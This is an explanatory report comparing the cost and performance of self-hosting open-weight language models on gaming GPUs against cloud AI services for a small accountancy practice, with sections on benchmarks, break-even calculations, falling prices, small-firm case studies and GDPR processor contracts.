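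With four users, each received 47 tokens per second, or 188 in total, so the card generated text no faster for four people than for one. The times also imply that answers were longer in the four-user test, at roughly 2,700 tokens instead of 1,900. With 1,900-token answers, the four users would have waited about 40 seconds.

A wait of 40 or 58 seconds matters for software that needs the whole answer before it can continue. It matters less for a person reading the answer as it appears, because 47 tokens a second is about 35 words a second, much faster than people read. Khalil and colleagues conclude that one card suits a single user or a small team. They add that their stress tests sent requests at the same moment, whereas people in an office would spread theirs out.

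Knoop and Holtmann are more optimistic. They tested 79 configurations of four open-weight models on the RTX 5060 Ti, the RTX 5070 Ti ($900, also 16 gigabytes) and the RTX 5090. The cheaper cards were slowest with long documents. When eight people at once asked Qwen3-8B about documents of 8,000 tokens, roughly 6,000 words, the RTX 5090 began answering after 0.45 seconds, the RTX 5070 Ti after 5.2 and the RTX 5060 Ti after 9.7. With short chats, even the RTX 5060 Ti began answering within 0.4 seconds for 64 people.

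A second graphics card helps with long documents but not always with short ones. Two RTX 5070 Ti cards cut the 5.2 seconds to 0.9. Two RTX 5090s were slower than one for 64 requests of 2,000 tokens each, because the cards have to exchange data at every step.

### Why they disagree

The serving software probably explains much of the difference. Khalil and colleagues used llama.cpp, which is popular for running models on personal computers, while Knoop and Holtmann used vLLM, which is designed to serve many users at once. Khalil and colleagues acknowledge that vLLM might have given very different results. They blame the poor scaling partly on the lack of continuous batching, which lets new requests join a batch already being processed, although they list that feature as switched on.

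The models also took up different amounts of memory. Khalil and colleagues stored theirs at about 6.6 bits per parameter, which took 25 gigabytes and left 7 for the notes on open requests. Qwen3-8B at 4 bits takes just over 4 gigabytes and leaves most of the card free. The newest Nvidia chips can also compute directly in NVFP4, the 4-bit format Knoop and Holtmann used, so the card spends no time converting numbers.

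GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI, allows the closest comparison between the two studies. Knoop and Holtmann also ran it on an RTX 5090. With four users asking about 8,000-token documents, it generated 320 tokens per second in total, or 80 per user. In Khalil and colleagues' test, four users got 47 tokens per second each with much shorter prompts. The tests didn't run the same model on both programs, so we can't say how much of the gap comes from the software and how much from the model and its number format.

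### How many of 20 staff one card can serve

Knoop and Holtmann report total throughput, which is enough to estimate how long a full answer takes. If *N* requests are always in progress and each answer has *L* tokens, a card that generates *R* tokens a second in total finishes each answer in *N × L ÷ R* seconds. The last column below assumes the longest answers the tests allowed, which were 256 tokens for short chats and 512 for questions about 8,000-token documents.

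| Card and model | Work | Requests at once | Answer begins | Answer ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 Ti, Qwen3-8B | Short chats | 32 | 0.2 s | 7 s |
| RTX 5060 Ti, GPT-OSS-20B | Short chats | 32 | 7.6 s | 17 s |
| RTX 5090, GPT-OSS-20B | Short chats | 32 | 0.1 s | 2.5 s |
| RTX 5060 Ti, Qwen3-8B | Documents | 8 | 9.7 s | 36 s |
| RTX 5090, Qwen3-8B | Documents | 8 | 0.45 s | 10 s |
| RTX 5090, GPT-OSS-20B | Documents | 4 | 0.5 s | 6 s |
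| RTX 5090, Gemma3-27B | Documents | 4 | 6.8 s | 18 s |

Google's Gemma3-27B is much slower than GPT-OSS-20B because it uses all of its 27 billion parameters for every token.

The load on the card depends on how many requests overlap. If each of the 20 people in the accountancy practice asks ten questions an hour, the card receives 200 requests an hour, or one every 18 seconds. For short chats, each answer takes at most 7 seconds on the cheapest card, so on average less than half a request is in progress. The card could also handle all 20 people asking at the same moment, since the test ran 32 requests at once.

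For documents, Gemma3-27B on the RTX 5090 needs up to 18 seconds per answer, so about one request is in progress on average. If questions arrive at random, more than four requests would be in progress at once less than 1% of the time. With 40 staff instead of 20, this would rise to about 5%, which most people would tolerate. One card could therefore serve the whole practice in an ordinary week. In the week before the tax deadline, 40 questions an hour from each of the 20 staff would come to 800, slightly more than the 785 the card can answer.

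The 40-page lease is more demanding, at roughly 27,000 tokens. When four users asked about documents of about that length, Gemma3-27B took 50 seconds to begin answering, while Qwen3-8B took under 4 seconds.

These estimates are too generous for the newest models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, ran Alibaba's August 2026 model on a laptop and a small desktop machine, where it wrote 15 to 30 tokens a second. It took 21 minutes and 22,276 tokens of reasoning to draw a pelican on a bicycle. With reasoning off, it took just over two minutes but drew a worse bicycle. A developer writing in the programming newsletter Pedal Assist Coding found that the model took 15 to 20 times as long as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet for some work on a Mac Studio.

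An RTX 5090 generated 112 tokens a second with Gemma3-27B. At that speed, if reasoning added 5,000 tokens to each answer, the card would finish about 73 answers an hour, enough for seven people asking ten questions each. This estimate is a little low, because the 112 includes time the card spent processing documents, and Willison got a 72% speed-up from a method in which a process that needs less compute guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks them. Even so, a practice that wants the model's best answers may need a second card.

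### What compression costs in quality

Storing Qwen3-8B at 4 bits per weight instead of 16 raised its throughput on the RTX 5090 from 260 to 411 tokens a second and lowered its score on each of Knoop and Holtmann's three quality tests by about two percentage points. With the same change, Gemma3-12B, a Google model, lost 4.1 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and 3.6 points on school maths problems.

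Gemma3-12B got 17.5% of the maths problems wrong at full precision and 21.1% at 4 bits, a rise of only 3.6 points but a fifth more errors. An older 4-bit format lost almost no accuracy on maths, but on Qwen3-8B it was about a quarter slower than the new one. An accountant who wants correct totals might reasonably prefer the slower format, though none of the three tests involved invoices or tax returns.

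Khalil and colleagues compared their compressed model with cloud models. It scored 83% on MMLU, against 92% for OpenAI's o3. On a 2025 maths competition for school students, it scored between 70% and 90% depending on how they sampled its answers, while o3 scored 86% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 55%. They took the cloud scores from public leaderboards, where testers may have used different settings. All the models they compared, including their own, have long been superseded.

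### How far behind the frontier

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, rated Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B level with GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting in April 2026, eight months after OpenAI released GPT-5 (*Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence*, 2026). By August, the successor Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on the company's index. Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that this matched GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's faster models, and was one point below two open-weight models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. At 4 bits, Qwen3.8 27B is a 17-gigabyte file, so it fits on an RTX 5090 with memory to spare.

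Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models of any size trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on its own index. If Qwen3.8 27B really matched the largest open models, it would trail the best closed ones by about the same amount.

The lag is likely to be longer in practice. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models on one gaming card were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, but warned that developers more often tune small open models to particular benchmarks. Such models may do worse on a firm's own invoices than their scores suggest. The lag also varies by skill. For open models of any size, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists gaps of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in working out furniture assembly from photos.

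On Epoch AI's index, one particular model that would fit on one card is further behind. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* gives 144 points to the hosted version of this 35-billion-parameter model from February 2026, against 173 for the best model Epoch AI tracks. If 8 points correspond to four months, 29 points correspond to more than 14 months. Some of that gap is due to the model's age, since the best score may be months newer.

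The gap is widest for AI agents on long tasks. In Vending-Bench 2, which is included on Epoch AI's page, the model runs a simulated vending-machine business. The best model finished with $16,843 and the 35-billion-parameter one with $463. Small mistakes add up over hundreds of decisions, so models that perform similarly on single questions can get very different results on a long job.

Alibaba's Qwen lab reports that its largest Qwen 3.8 model nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of coding agents (86.6 against 88.8) but trailed it on another (56.6 against 73.0). The Qwen model has 2.4 trillion parameters and, even at 4 bits per parameter, would need the memory of about 38 RTX 5090 graphics cards. A model that fits on one card is unlikely to do better than it on the second test.

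Reasoning narrows the gap but slows the model. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* gave Qwen3.8 27B a score of 303 at its highest reasoning setting, 283 at its lowest and 262 with reasoning off. The lowest setting provides about half of the benefit, so it is a good starting point for a small firm that shares one card, as Willison also recommends.

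### Work that fits on one card

A lag of several months matters only for work that the frontier models of several months ago could not do well. Those models could already reword an email, draft an engagement letter or summarise a meeting well, so on these tasks the accountancy practice would probably notice the difference in speed before any difference in quality.

Answering questions about a client's file is also a suitable task if the software first looks up the relevant pages and keeps the prompt to roughly 8,000 tokens. The model then needs little knowledge of its own. Reading supplier invoices looks feasible too. Qwen3.8 27B accepts images, and in Willison's test it located two pelicans in a photograph almost exactly, though that is much easier than reading a crumpled receipt.

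Even the cheapest card is suitable for jobs that can run overnight. At the speed in the document test, an RTX 5060 Ti could process about 11,000 documents of 8,000 tokens each between 6 p.m. and 8 a.m. The ten-second delay before each answer begins wouldn't matter because nobody would be waiting for it.

A small model can also learn a fixed procedure. In *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights*, Dennis, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained models of 3 and 8 billion parameters on thousands of artificial conversations about booking travel, fixing problems with Zoom and filing insurance claims, a procedure with 55 steps. The 8-billion-parameter models reached 87% to 98% of the quality scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model of late 2025 that had the full procedure in its prompt. They scored lowest on accuracy of information in the Zoom task, where they had to know the product as well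 as the steps. The customers were simulated and the main judge was another copy of Claude, although a second judge, an OpenAI model, gave similar results.

The trained model still failed in 9% of the insurance conversations. A practice could use such a model to collect documents from new clients, with a person checking the result, but it would be a poor choice for telling them what they owe. Training the 3-billion-parameter travel model took about three and a half hours on a single RTX 5090, whereas the larger models needed eight data-centre cards, which a small firm would have to rent.

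Knoop and Holtmann also tested three customised versions of one model on a single card, picking one at random for each request. The practice could keep one version for letters and another for invoices. They report that switching between versions has almost no effect on performance, but they compared these results with tests that used much shorter prompts, so they did not measure the effect of switching separately.

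A small self-hosted model suits some coding tasks but not others. Running on the small desktop machine, Qwen3.8 27B gave Willison a solid explanation of how a program handled logins, and it wrote and tested a script that converted a file from one format to another. The practice could use it to write a small tool that renames client files. Linking the ledger to several outside systems, or leaving an agent to reconcile a client's whole year unsupervised, is much closer to the long jobs on which small models fall furthest behind. For that work the practice would do better with a frontier model through an API, even if it runs everything else on its own hardware.

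## Cost calculations: cloud services against a firm's own server

One gaming card can probably serve a 20-person accountancy practice, but owning it may still cost more than paying a cloud provider. The firm pays for the hardware once, then a smaller amount each month for electricity and upkeep. It breaks even when the cloud bills it has avoided cover both:

*months to break even = hardware cost ÷ (monthly cloud bill − monthly running cost)*

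A firm that replaces a $120 monthly cloud bill with hardware that costs $2,000 to buy and $20 a month to run breaks even after 20 months. If the server costs as much to run as the cloud service, the firm never breaks even. Published break-even times for the same graphics card range from four days to 24 years, mostly because they are based on very different cloud bills.

### A $2,000 card against GPT-5

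Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, calculate break-even points for nine open-weight models. One of their suggestions for small firms is Qwen3-30B on an RTX 5090 priced at $2,000. They find that the card pays for itself in 2.5 months compared with using OpenAI's GPT-5.

GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Pan and colleagues assume one input token for every two output tokens, which gives an average of $7.08 per million. They also assume the card generates 180 tokens a second continuously through every working day, or 114 million tokens a month. Those tokens would cost $808 from GPT-5 and about $14 in electricity on the card, so the firm would save $794 a month.

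The result therefore holds for a firm that needs 114 million tokens a month, but Pan and colleagues put small firms below 10 million. At 10 million, the monthly GPT-5 bill is $71 and the card takes 35 months to pay for itself. The calculation also excludes staff time, which they leave for later work. If someone spends two hours a month on updates and restarts at $60 an hour, upkeep costs $120, more than the cloud bill.

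| Tokens a month | GPT-5 bill | Break-even, electricity only | Break-even with two hours of upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 114 million | $808 | 2.5 months | 3 months |
| 50 million | $354 | 6 months | 9 months |
| 10 million | $71 | 35 months | Never |
| 10 million, nine-tenths of them input | $21 | 22 years | Never |

The last row is closer to office work. An accountant who asks about a 40-page lease sends about 27,000 tokens and gets back a few hundred, and input tokens cost an eighth as much as output tokens. When nine-tenths of the tokens are input, the firm would need almost eight years to recover the cost of its server, even if electricity were free.

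The calculation understates what the card can do with long documents, because a card reads much faster than it writes. In Knoop and Holtmann's tests, an RTX 5090 running the smaller Qwen3-8B wrote 411 tokens a second and read about 16 document tokens for each token it wrote. At that rate it would process more than 4 billion tokens in a working month. A firm with enough documents to use that capacity would break even very quickly, but other firms would gain nothing from the spare capacity.

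The choice of cloud model matters as much as the volume. Pan and colleagues find a break-even point of 0.3 months against Claude 4 Opus, which cost about eight times as much as GPT-5 on their mix of tokens. Even at 10 million tokens a month, and with two hours of upkeep, the card would become cheaper than Claude 4 Opus after about five months. But a firm satisfied with a 30-billion-parameter model could buy a cheap cloud model instead of the most expensive one.

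### Thirty million tokens a day

Knoop and Holtmann compare the card with cheap cloud models, which they consider about as capable as the models they tested. An RTX 5090 breaks even against OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, at January 2026 prices, after 292 days if the firm uses 30 million tokens a day. At one million a day, it takes 8,772 days, or 24 years, which is longer than anyone will use the card.

They describe 30 million tokens a day as moderate use by a small team or department. At 256 tokens per answer, that is about 117,000 answers a day, or nearly 5,900 for each person in the accountancy practice. If the practice's 20 staff each asked ten questions an hour, they would need about 0.4 million tokens of answers a day. The card could write the 30 million tokens in 73 minutes if the questions were short and arrived 128 at a time. With documents of 8,000 tokens, it would need 20 hours a day.

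Knoop and Holtmann also count different tokens for the server and the cloud. For the server, they measure electricity per million output tokens. For the cloud, they use the average of the input and output prices, about $0.23 per million, as if half the 30 million tokens were input. If all 30 million are output, as they are for the server, the cloud customer also pays for the input. With short chats that have as much input as output, the daily cloud bill doubles to $13.50 and the card breaks even in about 150 days. With 8,000-token documents, the bill is $36 a day and the card breaks even in 57 days.

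Consistent counting therefore helps the server, but only at a volume that few small firms will reach. If all 1,600 of the practice's daily questions concerned 8,000-token documents, a heavy load for 20 people, GPT-5 nano would cost about $22 a month. At that rate, the $2,000 card would take nearly eight years to recover its price, again assuming free electricity and no upkeep.

A single RTX 5090 could not handle the monthly workload in one of Knoop and Holtmann's examples. They estimate that the card could answer 10 million document questions a month for about $290 of electricity. At their cost per token, $290 pays for 10 billion tokens, which the card would take 281 days to generate.

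### Paying for idle hours

These calculations go wrong mainly because a machine costs the same whether or not anyone uses it. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured how much this matters on the H100, a data-centre card that rents for $6.98 an hour on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The cost of a rented machine is

*dollars per million output tokens = hourly price × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second)*

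At one request a second, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, generated about 255 tokens a second at a cost of $7.60 per million tokens. At full load, on the same hardware and at the same hourly price, it generated 6,238 tokens a second at $0.31 per million, so each token cost 24 times as much at the lower load.

Patil gives a range of $0.21 to $15.25, which exaggerates the effect of load a little because the low figure comes from one model on one card and the high figure from a different model on two. For any one model at a fixed precision, cost fell by a factor of 17 to 36 between one request a second and full load. Patil criticises Pan and colleagues and most online cost calculators for assuming full use or leaving users to guess the level of use.

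The accountancy practice's load is far below the lightest in these tests. Even if each employee asked ten questions an hour, the practice would send only one request every 18 seconds. If every answer had 256 tokens, an H100 would cost the practice $136 per million output tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $15 per million, plus a smaller charge for input.

A firm also cannot reach the lowest cost in practice if people are waiting for answers. At the load that made Llama cheapest, the slowest 1% of answers took more than seven seconds to begin. Patil required 99% of answers to begin within 0.3 seconds and set a similar limit on writing speed. The cheapest load that met both limits cost 13% to 91% more per token than full load.

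Server makers' figures also need adjusting for actual use. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), who work for the server maker Lenovo, put the cost of a server with eight data-centre cards at $1.013 million over five years, including power and maintenance, in *The Reasoning Tax*. That is about 38 cents a minute if the server is in use every minute of the five years. They concede that cloud services may remain the better choice where use is low or comes in bursts.

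*From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) simulates the finances of teams that watch company networks for attacks, counting the staff time AI saves, the time spent checking its output and the cost of redoing mistakes. At typical numbers of security alerts, graphics cards for a self-hosted model cost more than the staff time it saves is worth. Most of the simulated cloud arrangements also lose money, and accuracy affects the outcome more than the price of the model does. A small firm could therefore choose the cheapest way to run AI and still lose money on it.

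### Caching, sharing and a coding agent

Cloud providers have also become cheaper for the common task of processing the same long text more than once. With prompt caching, the provider can reuse what it computed the first time and charge much less. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 normally costs $5 per million input tokens, but $6.25 for text it stores for reuse and $0.50 for text it has already stored. If someone at the practice asks five questions in a row about the 27,000-token lease, the lease's input tokens cost $0.68 without caching and $0.22 with it.

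Savings are much larger for AI agents, which resend the whole conversation at every step. Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, recorded eight weeks of work by one developer at Pegatron, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer. The developer used Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 through Anthropic's API for the first four weeks, and the open-weight models GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2, stored at 4 bits, on the company's own server for the other four.

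The Claude agent processed 15.3 billion tokens in four weeks, and 99.3% of its input came from the cache. At Anthropic's list prices, this cost $8,785, compared with about $77,000 without caching. GLM needed at least four Nvidia B200 cards, which Peng and colleagues priced at the rental rate of $16 an hour for all four. Reserving them for the whole four weeks costs $10,752. If the developer pays for only 160 hours and coworkers use the rest, the cost is $2,560.

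| Cost over four weeks | Claude through the API | GLM, shared server | GLM, dedicated server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $8,785 | $2,560 | $10,752 |
| Power, upkeep and space | – | $893 | $893 |
| Developer's time on repairs | $989 | $2,406 | $2,406 |
| Total | $9,774 | $5,859 | $14,051 |

Labour costs more with GLM because its output needed more repairs. About 75% of the changes the developer made with GLM were repairs, compared with 46% with Claude. Peng and colleagues allow 15 minutes for each repair at $35 an hour. At that rate, the extra repairs cost far less than the shared server saves, and they would cancel the saving only if the developer earned about $132 an hour.

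Whether the server is cheaper than the API depends on sharing its cost. On Peng and colleagues' figures, the server remains cheaper as long as the developer pays for no more than about 405 of the 672 hours and someone else pays for the rest. The upkeep figure also assumes sharing, because it divides one engineer's salary among about 100 developers, at $30 each. A software company with three developers would have to find a few hours of a similar engineer's time by itself.

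Running GLM through a hosting company would have been cheaper than using either server. GLM cost $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens in mid-2026. The GLM agent read about 900 million tokens and wrote 5 million, which would have cost $1,283 even without a caching discount. Adding the cost of the same repairs would bring the total to $3,689, compared with $5,859 for the shared server. Peng and colleagues compare Claude's API only with the company's own server, so they leave out the cheapest option.

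The study's only subject, who is also its first author, knew what was being tested and always used Claude first. The two agents also used different software and very different numbers of tokens. The study is therefore better evidence of how the costs add up than of how much worse GLM is at programming. This one developer used far more tokens than a whole office of people asking questions, which shows where heavy use comes from.

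### What a graphics card costs now

Pan and colleagues, like Knoop and Holtmann, use the RTX 5090's list price of $2,000, which is badly out of date. A standard card cost $5,090 in September, according to TechSpot's *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* puts the cheapest air-cooled cards at three times the list price (about $6,000) or more. By 8 November, Amazon was offering one for $7,679.80, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 disappears from Lenovo and HP*.

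Cheaper cards have risen in price too. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics cards became 35% more expensive in three months. Stockton (2026), in *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000*, reports that the RTX 5080, the next card down, now costs what the RTX 5090 did at launch. The RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the 17-gigabyte Qwen3.8 27B.

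Memory chips are in short supply, and graphics cards need a lot of them. The Next Web reports that Asus and Gigabyte, which build cards around Nvidia's chips, have raised prices across their ranges twice this year. Asus cancelled an order for a $4,429 card because it could no longer supply the card at that price. For a while a firm could pay less by buying a whole computer, since HP was selling one with an RTX 5090 for $4,389.99, less than the card alone, according to Windows Central (2026). By November, TechRadar found no such desktop readily available from HP or Lenovo.

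If the card in Pan and colleagues' example costs $6,000, it takes 7.6 months to break even at full capacity instead of 2.5. At 10 million tokens a month, it takes almost nine years, not counting upkeep.

The formula also leaves out resale value. A firm that bought an RTX 5090 at its list price could probably sell it today for more than it paid, but a card bought now may lose much of its value when the shortage ends.

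### Five options for the accountancy practice

Suppose each of the practice's 20 staff asks 20 questions a day, with an average of 4,000 tokens in the question and its documents and 500 in the answer. Over 22 working days that makes 8,800 questions, 35.2 million input tokens and 4.4 million output tokens. This is a fairly busy office, with about four times the volume that Pan and colleagues allow for a small firm.

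The table uses these prices and assumptions:

- **Subscriptions** cost $25 per person a month, the same illustrative price as before.
- **A frontier model through an API** costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. These were the mid-2026 prices of Claude Opus 4.8.
- **A hosted open-weight model** costs $1.40 and $4.40, the mid-2026 prices of GLM-5.2.
- **A rented GPU** costs $4 an hour and runs for 176 hours a month. Peng and colleagues found B200 cards at $3.70 to $5.90 an hour in June and July.
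- **An owned server** costs $7,500, of which the card is $6,000. The practice uses it for three years and pays about $20 a month for electricity.
- **Labour** costs $60 an hour. Setting up takes 8 hours for subscriptions, 40 for either API and 80 for self-hosting. Upkeep takes 1, 3 and 8 hours a month respectively.

| Monthly cost | Service or hardware | Set-up, spread over three years | Upkeep | Total |
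|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | $500 | $13 | $60 | $573 |
| Frontier model through an API | $286 | $67 | $180 | $533 |
| Hosted open-weight model | $69 | $67 | $180 | $316 |
| Rented GPU | $704 | $133 | $480 | $1,317 |
| Owned server | $228 | $133 | $480 | $841 |

In the first column, the owned server costs less than half as much as the subscriptions, but adding labour makes it more expensive. Even if the machine were free, the practice would pay $633 a month for electricity, set-up and upkeep, more than for any of the three cloud services. A rented GPU would cost $613 a month even with no rental charge.

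The upkeep hours are guesses. The owned server costs less than the subscriptions if upkeep takes less than about three and a half hours a month, and less than the frontier API if it takes less than about three. It costs more than the hosted model even with no upkeep, since hardware, electricity and set-up already cost $361. Eight hours a month comes to $5,760 a year, well below the $10,000 for a contractor in the earlier example, so the table may understate the cost of self-hosting.

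The subscriptions include a finished program that anyone can use, while the other four options need someone to install one. The API and the subscriptions may give access to a frontier model, and the hosted GLM-5.2, with 753 billion parameters, is much larger than any model that fits on the practice's own card. The practice would therefore pay more for its own server and get a smaller model. Subscription usage limits could also matter, though 20 questions a day is modest.

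The subscriptions and the frontier API cost almost the same here, so the choice between them depends on how unevenly staff use AI. If only five people asked questions, the API bill would fall to about $72. The subscription bill would fall only if the practice noticed the 15 unused subscriptions and cancelled them.

### Falling prices

The table assumes that prices stay the same for three years, which is unlikely. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a firm could expect to pay roughly a thirteenth as much next year for the same work at the same quality.

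If the price falls by a factor *f* every year and the firm's workload stays the same, then

*total of all future cloud bills = this month's bill ÷ (1 − f^(−1/12))*

If cloud prices fall 13-fold a year (*f* = 13), or about 19% a month, a firm's total future spending on the same work is only 5.2 times this month's bill. A firm that spends $500 this month would spend about $2,600 in total, however many years it continued. Hardware that costs more than that would never pay for itself, even if it cost nothing to run.

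This is much stricter than the standard formula. At the list price, Pan and colleagues' fully used card would still break even in about three months. At $6,000 it never would, because the GPT-5 bills it replaces total less than $4,200. To break even, the $7,500 server would have to replace a cloud bill of more than $1,440 a month, not counting what the practice would pay someone to maintain it.

The rate at which prices fall is uncertain and varies by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Another estimate it cites is 24.5-fold for one set of maths problems but only 3.2-fold for a harder competition. If prices fall 3.2-fold a year, all future cloud bills add up to about 11 months of today's. The hardware has more time to pay for itself than it would if prices fell faster, but it still won't break even if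 that takes two or three years of today's bills.

Real bills fall more slowly than this because firms rarely keep buying last year's quality. In 2025 GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and in mid-2026 its successor GPT-5.5 cost $5 and $30. The price of Anthropic's best model fell from $15 and $75 to $5 and $25. A firm that always uses the newest model may pay more for better answers.

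A firm that owns a graphics card can also get more value from it over time by downloading better models for free. This doesn't solve the break-even problem, because hosting companies can run the same small models, and competition pushes down what they charge. The fair comparison is always with the current cloud price of the model the card runs, which is the price that falls fastest.

Falling prices also affect when to buy. If a firm postpones buying hardware for a year and uses a cloud service in the meantime, the most it loses is a year of cloud bills, which fall over that time. It can also still buy a card after the memory shortage. In adoption theory, this is the value of waiting.

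### When self-hosting is cheaper

A firm's own server is cheaper if it is busy for most of its life. For the practice, the server would cost the same as the hosted open-weight model at about 340 million tokens a month, or 170 questions a day from every employee. It would cost the same as the frontier API at about 42 questions a day from each. Few offices will reach these volumes through typed questions, but a firm whose software calls a model for every incoming email might. If prices fell 13-fold in a year, the threshold for matching the open-weight model would rise to about 4.5 billion tokens a month.

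Overnight work is the most promising case for a firm's own server. An RTX 5060 Ti, which lists at $500, can read 11,000 documents a night. Processing that many each night with GPT-5 nano would cost about $150 a month, or about $75 at the half-price rate that Patil reports for jobs that can wait. At that rate, the card would break even in roughly seven months, before labour. A company that digitises archives could have that many documents, but an accountancy practice would run out in a week.

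If a firm already has the hardware, its price is no longer part of the decision. An architect's office with powerful graphics workstations could run a model on them at night for the cost of electricity and some staff time. For the practice, already having the hardware would cut the cost of its own server to $153 a month before upkeep. The server would then cost less than the hosted model if upkeep took less than about two and a half hours a month.

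Cheap labour has the same effect. If an employee enjoys looking after the server and has time to spare, the real cost of upkeep may be much less than $60 an hour. The saving disappears if that employee leaves or would otherwise be working for clients.

Several small firms could also share a server. Ten practices would split the cost of the hardware and, more importantly, the upkeep. If the shared server needed the same eight hours of upkeep a month, each practice would pay about $84 a month in total, and the server would be busy more often. The arrangement would work only if the practices trusted each other, or their contractor, with client files.

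A firm may rule out a model hosted by another company for reasons other than money. Self-hosting can then be the cheapest option left, and the firm chooses between owning a machine and renting one. The practice's own machine costs $228 a month before labour, as much as 57 hours on a rented GPU. If the practice needed a private model only in the three weeks before the tax deadline, it could rent a GPU for 120 hours at about $480 a year, compared with about $2,700 a year for its own server.

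## Case reports and contracts: data protection, dependence and upkeep

The accountancy practice would pay more for its own server than for any of the three cloud services, so it would need a reason other than money to buy one. Advocates of self-hosting cite privacy and independence from suppliers. The evidence on both comes from case reports, contracts and laws.

### Six small firms that use AI

In its discussion paper for the G7, the OECD describes seven small businesses that use AI, partly in their owners' words. Six of them are far enough apart to compare:

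| Firm | What it wanted | What it uses | Difficulty it reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee roaster, San Francisco | To save the owner time on an online shop | ChatGPT | The owner checks all output three times |
| Bakery, Sèvres (France) | Personalised biscuits and quicker office work | ChatGPT, and Midjourney for images | Keeping a "human touch" |
| Bag manufacturer, Provaglio d'Iseo (Italy) | Better analysis of its production capacity | ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and machine-learning models | Connecting AI to the rest of the company, and staff learning |
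| Wholesaler, Tokyo | Faster replies to foreign buyers, in their languages | Its own AI agents | None |
| Medical-records company, Calgary | Transcribed clinical notes and analysed lab reports | Models on Amazon's cloud, plus ChatGPT and Gemini in the office | None |
| Biotech company, Cambridge (UK) | Treatments for rare diseases | Its own machine-learning models, plus cloud coding assistants | Nothing specific |

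The roaster and the bakery needed little to get started. Both already sold online, and the bakery's staff taught themselves, which fits Cohen and Levinthal's idea that firms build on related knowledge. The Italian and Canadian firms had government support.

The three firms with customised systems report no particular trouble, while the roaster, which uses a chatbot, reports a good deal. Building a drug-discovery model is unlikely to go more smoothly than writing product descriptions, so the OECD's short boxes probably describe the advanced firms' finished systems and leave out how the firms built them.

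Time spent checking reduces the time an assistant saves, so a firm that checks as carefully as the roaster needs more users to recover its fixed costs.

The Calgary company runs its platform on Amazon's servers even though it handles medical records, which are among the most sensitive kinds of business data. Its example shows that sensitive data need not rule out the cloud, though it does not prove that the arrangement is safe. The biotech company builds the models that set it apart from competitors and rents ordinary coding help from American providers. For a small firm, this mixture is probably more realistic than building everything or renting everything.

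Only the biotech company might be self-hosting a language model. Its staff search internal documents through a chat tool, but the OECD does not specify where the model runs. Published cases of small firms running language models on their own servers are scarce. LexBlog's *Get Off the Cloud* (2026), for example, argues that law firms should run models locally but does not follow a firm that did.

### Failures seldom become case studies

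None of the six cases includes the cost of the AI, the time it took to set up, or sales before and after adoption. The only figure given is that 45% of the roaster's business comes from its online shop, which it had before ChatGPT.

Publishers also choose firms that succeeded. Innovate UK's *Unlocking UK Economic Growth through AI* (2026) presents businesses that have used AI effectively, to help smaller firms that are unsure where to start. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade added case studies of seven firms to its 2026 survey, including a hotel, a coach company, a fashion retailer and a design agency, and all seven had adopted AI. Six of the accounts, however, have a section on barriers to wider use, which is more than most collections offer.

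Case reports can show that something is possible and how a firm went about it, but not how often AI succeeds. If 100 firms try AI and a publisher picks ten that did well, the ten stories will read the same whether 20 firms succeeded or 90. Future Skills Centre's *AI in Action for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2026), a Canadian collection, cautions about its own examples that adoption does not necessarily bring the results a firm wants. The most instructive cases would be firms that meant to adopt AI and never did, but collections of success stories leave them out.

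Companies that sell AI can also influence case reports by teaching the people who appear in them. *Digital and AI adoption among UK SMEs* features Kirsty Lockwood, who runs an upholstery micro-business in Mid-Wales and says she has to be "an expert in everything". Her remark reflects the argument that AI supplies skills a small firm lacks. She learned what AI could do at workshops run by Google, which sells it, in an area with poor internet connections.

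### What a firm must agree with an AI provider

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a firm that decides why and how to use personal data is the *controller*, and a company that handles the data on its behalf is a *processor*. British law is very similar. When an accountancy practice puts client files into a cloud assistant, the practice is normally the controller and the AI provider is its processor, and the practice remains answerable for what happens to them.

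Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract between the firm, as controller, and the AI provider, as processor. The processor must act only on the controller's documented instructions, keep the data confidential and secure, and delete or return it when the service ends. It must also tell the controller about any other companies it brings in. A 20-person firm will accept OpenAI's standard data-processing agreement rather than negotiate its own, so its main task is to make sure the agreement covers the plan it buys.

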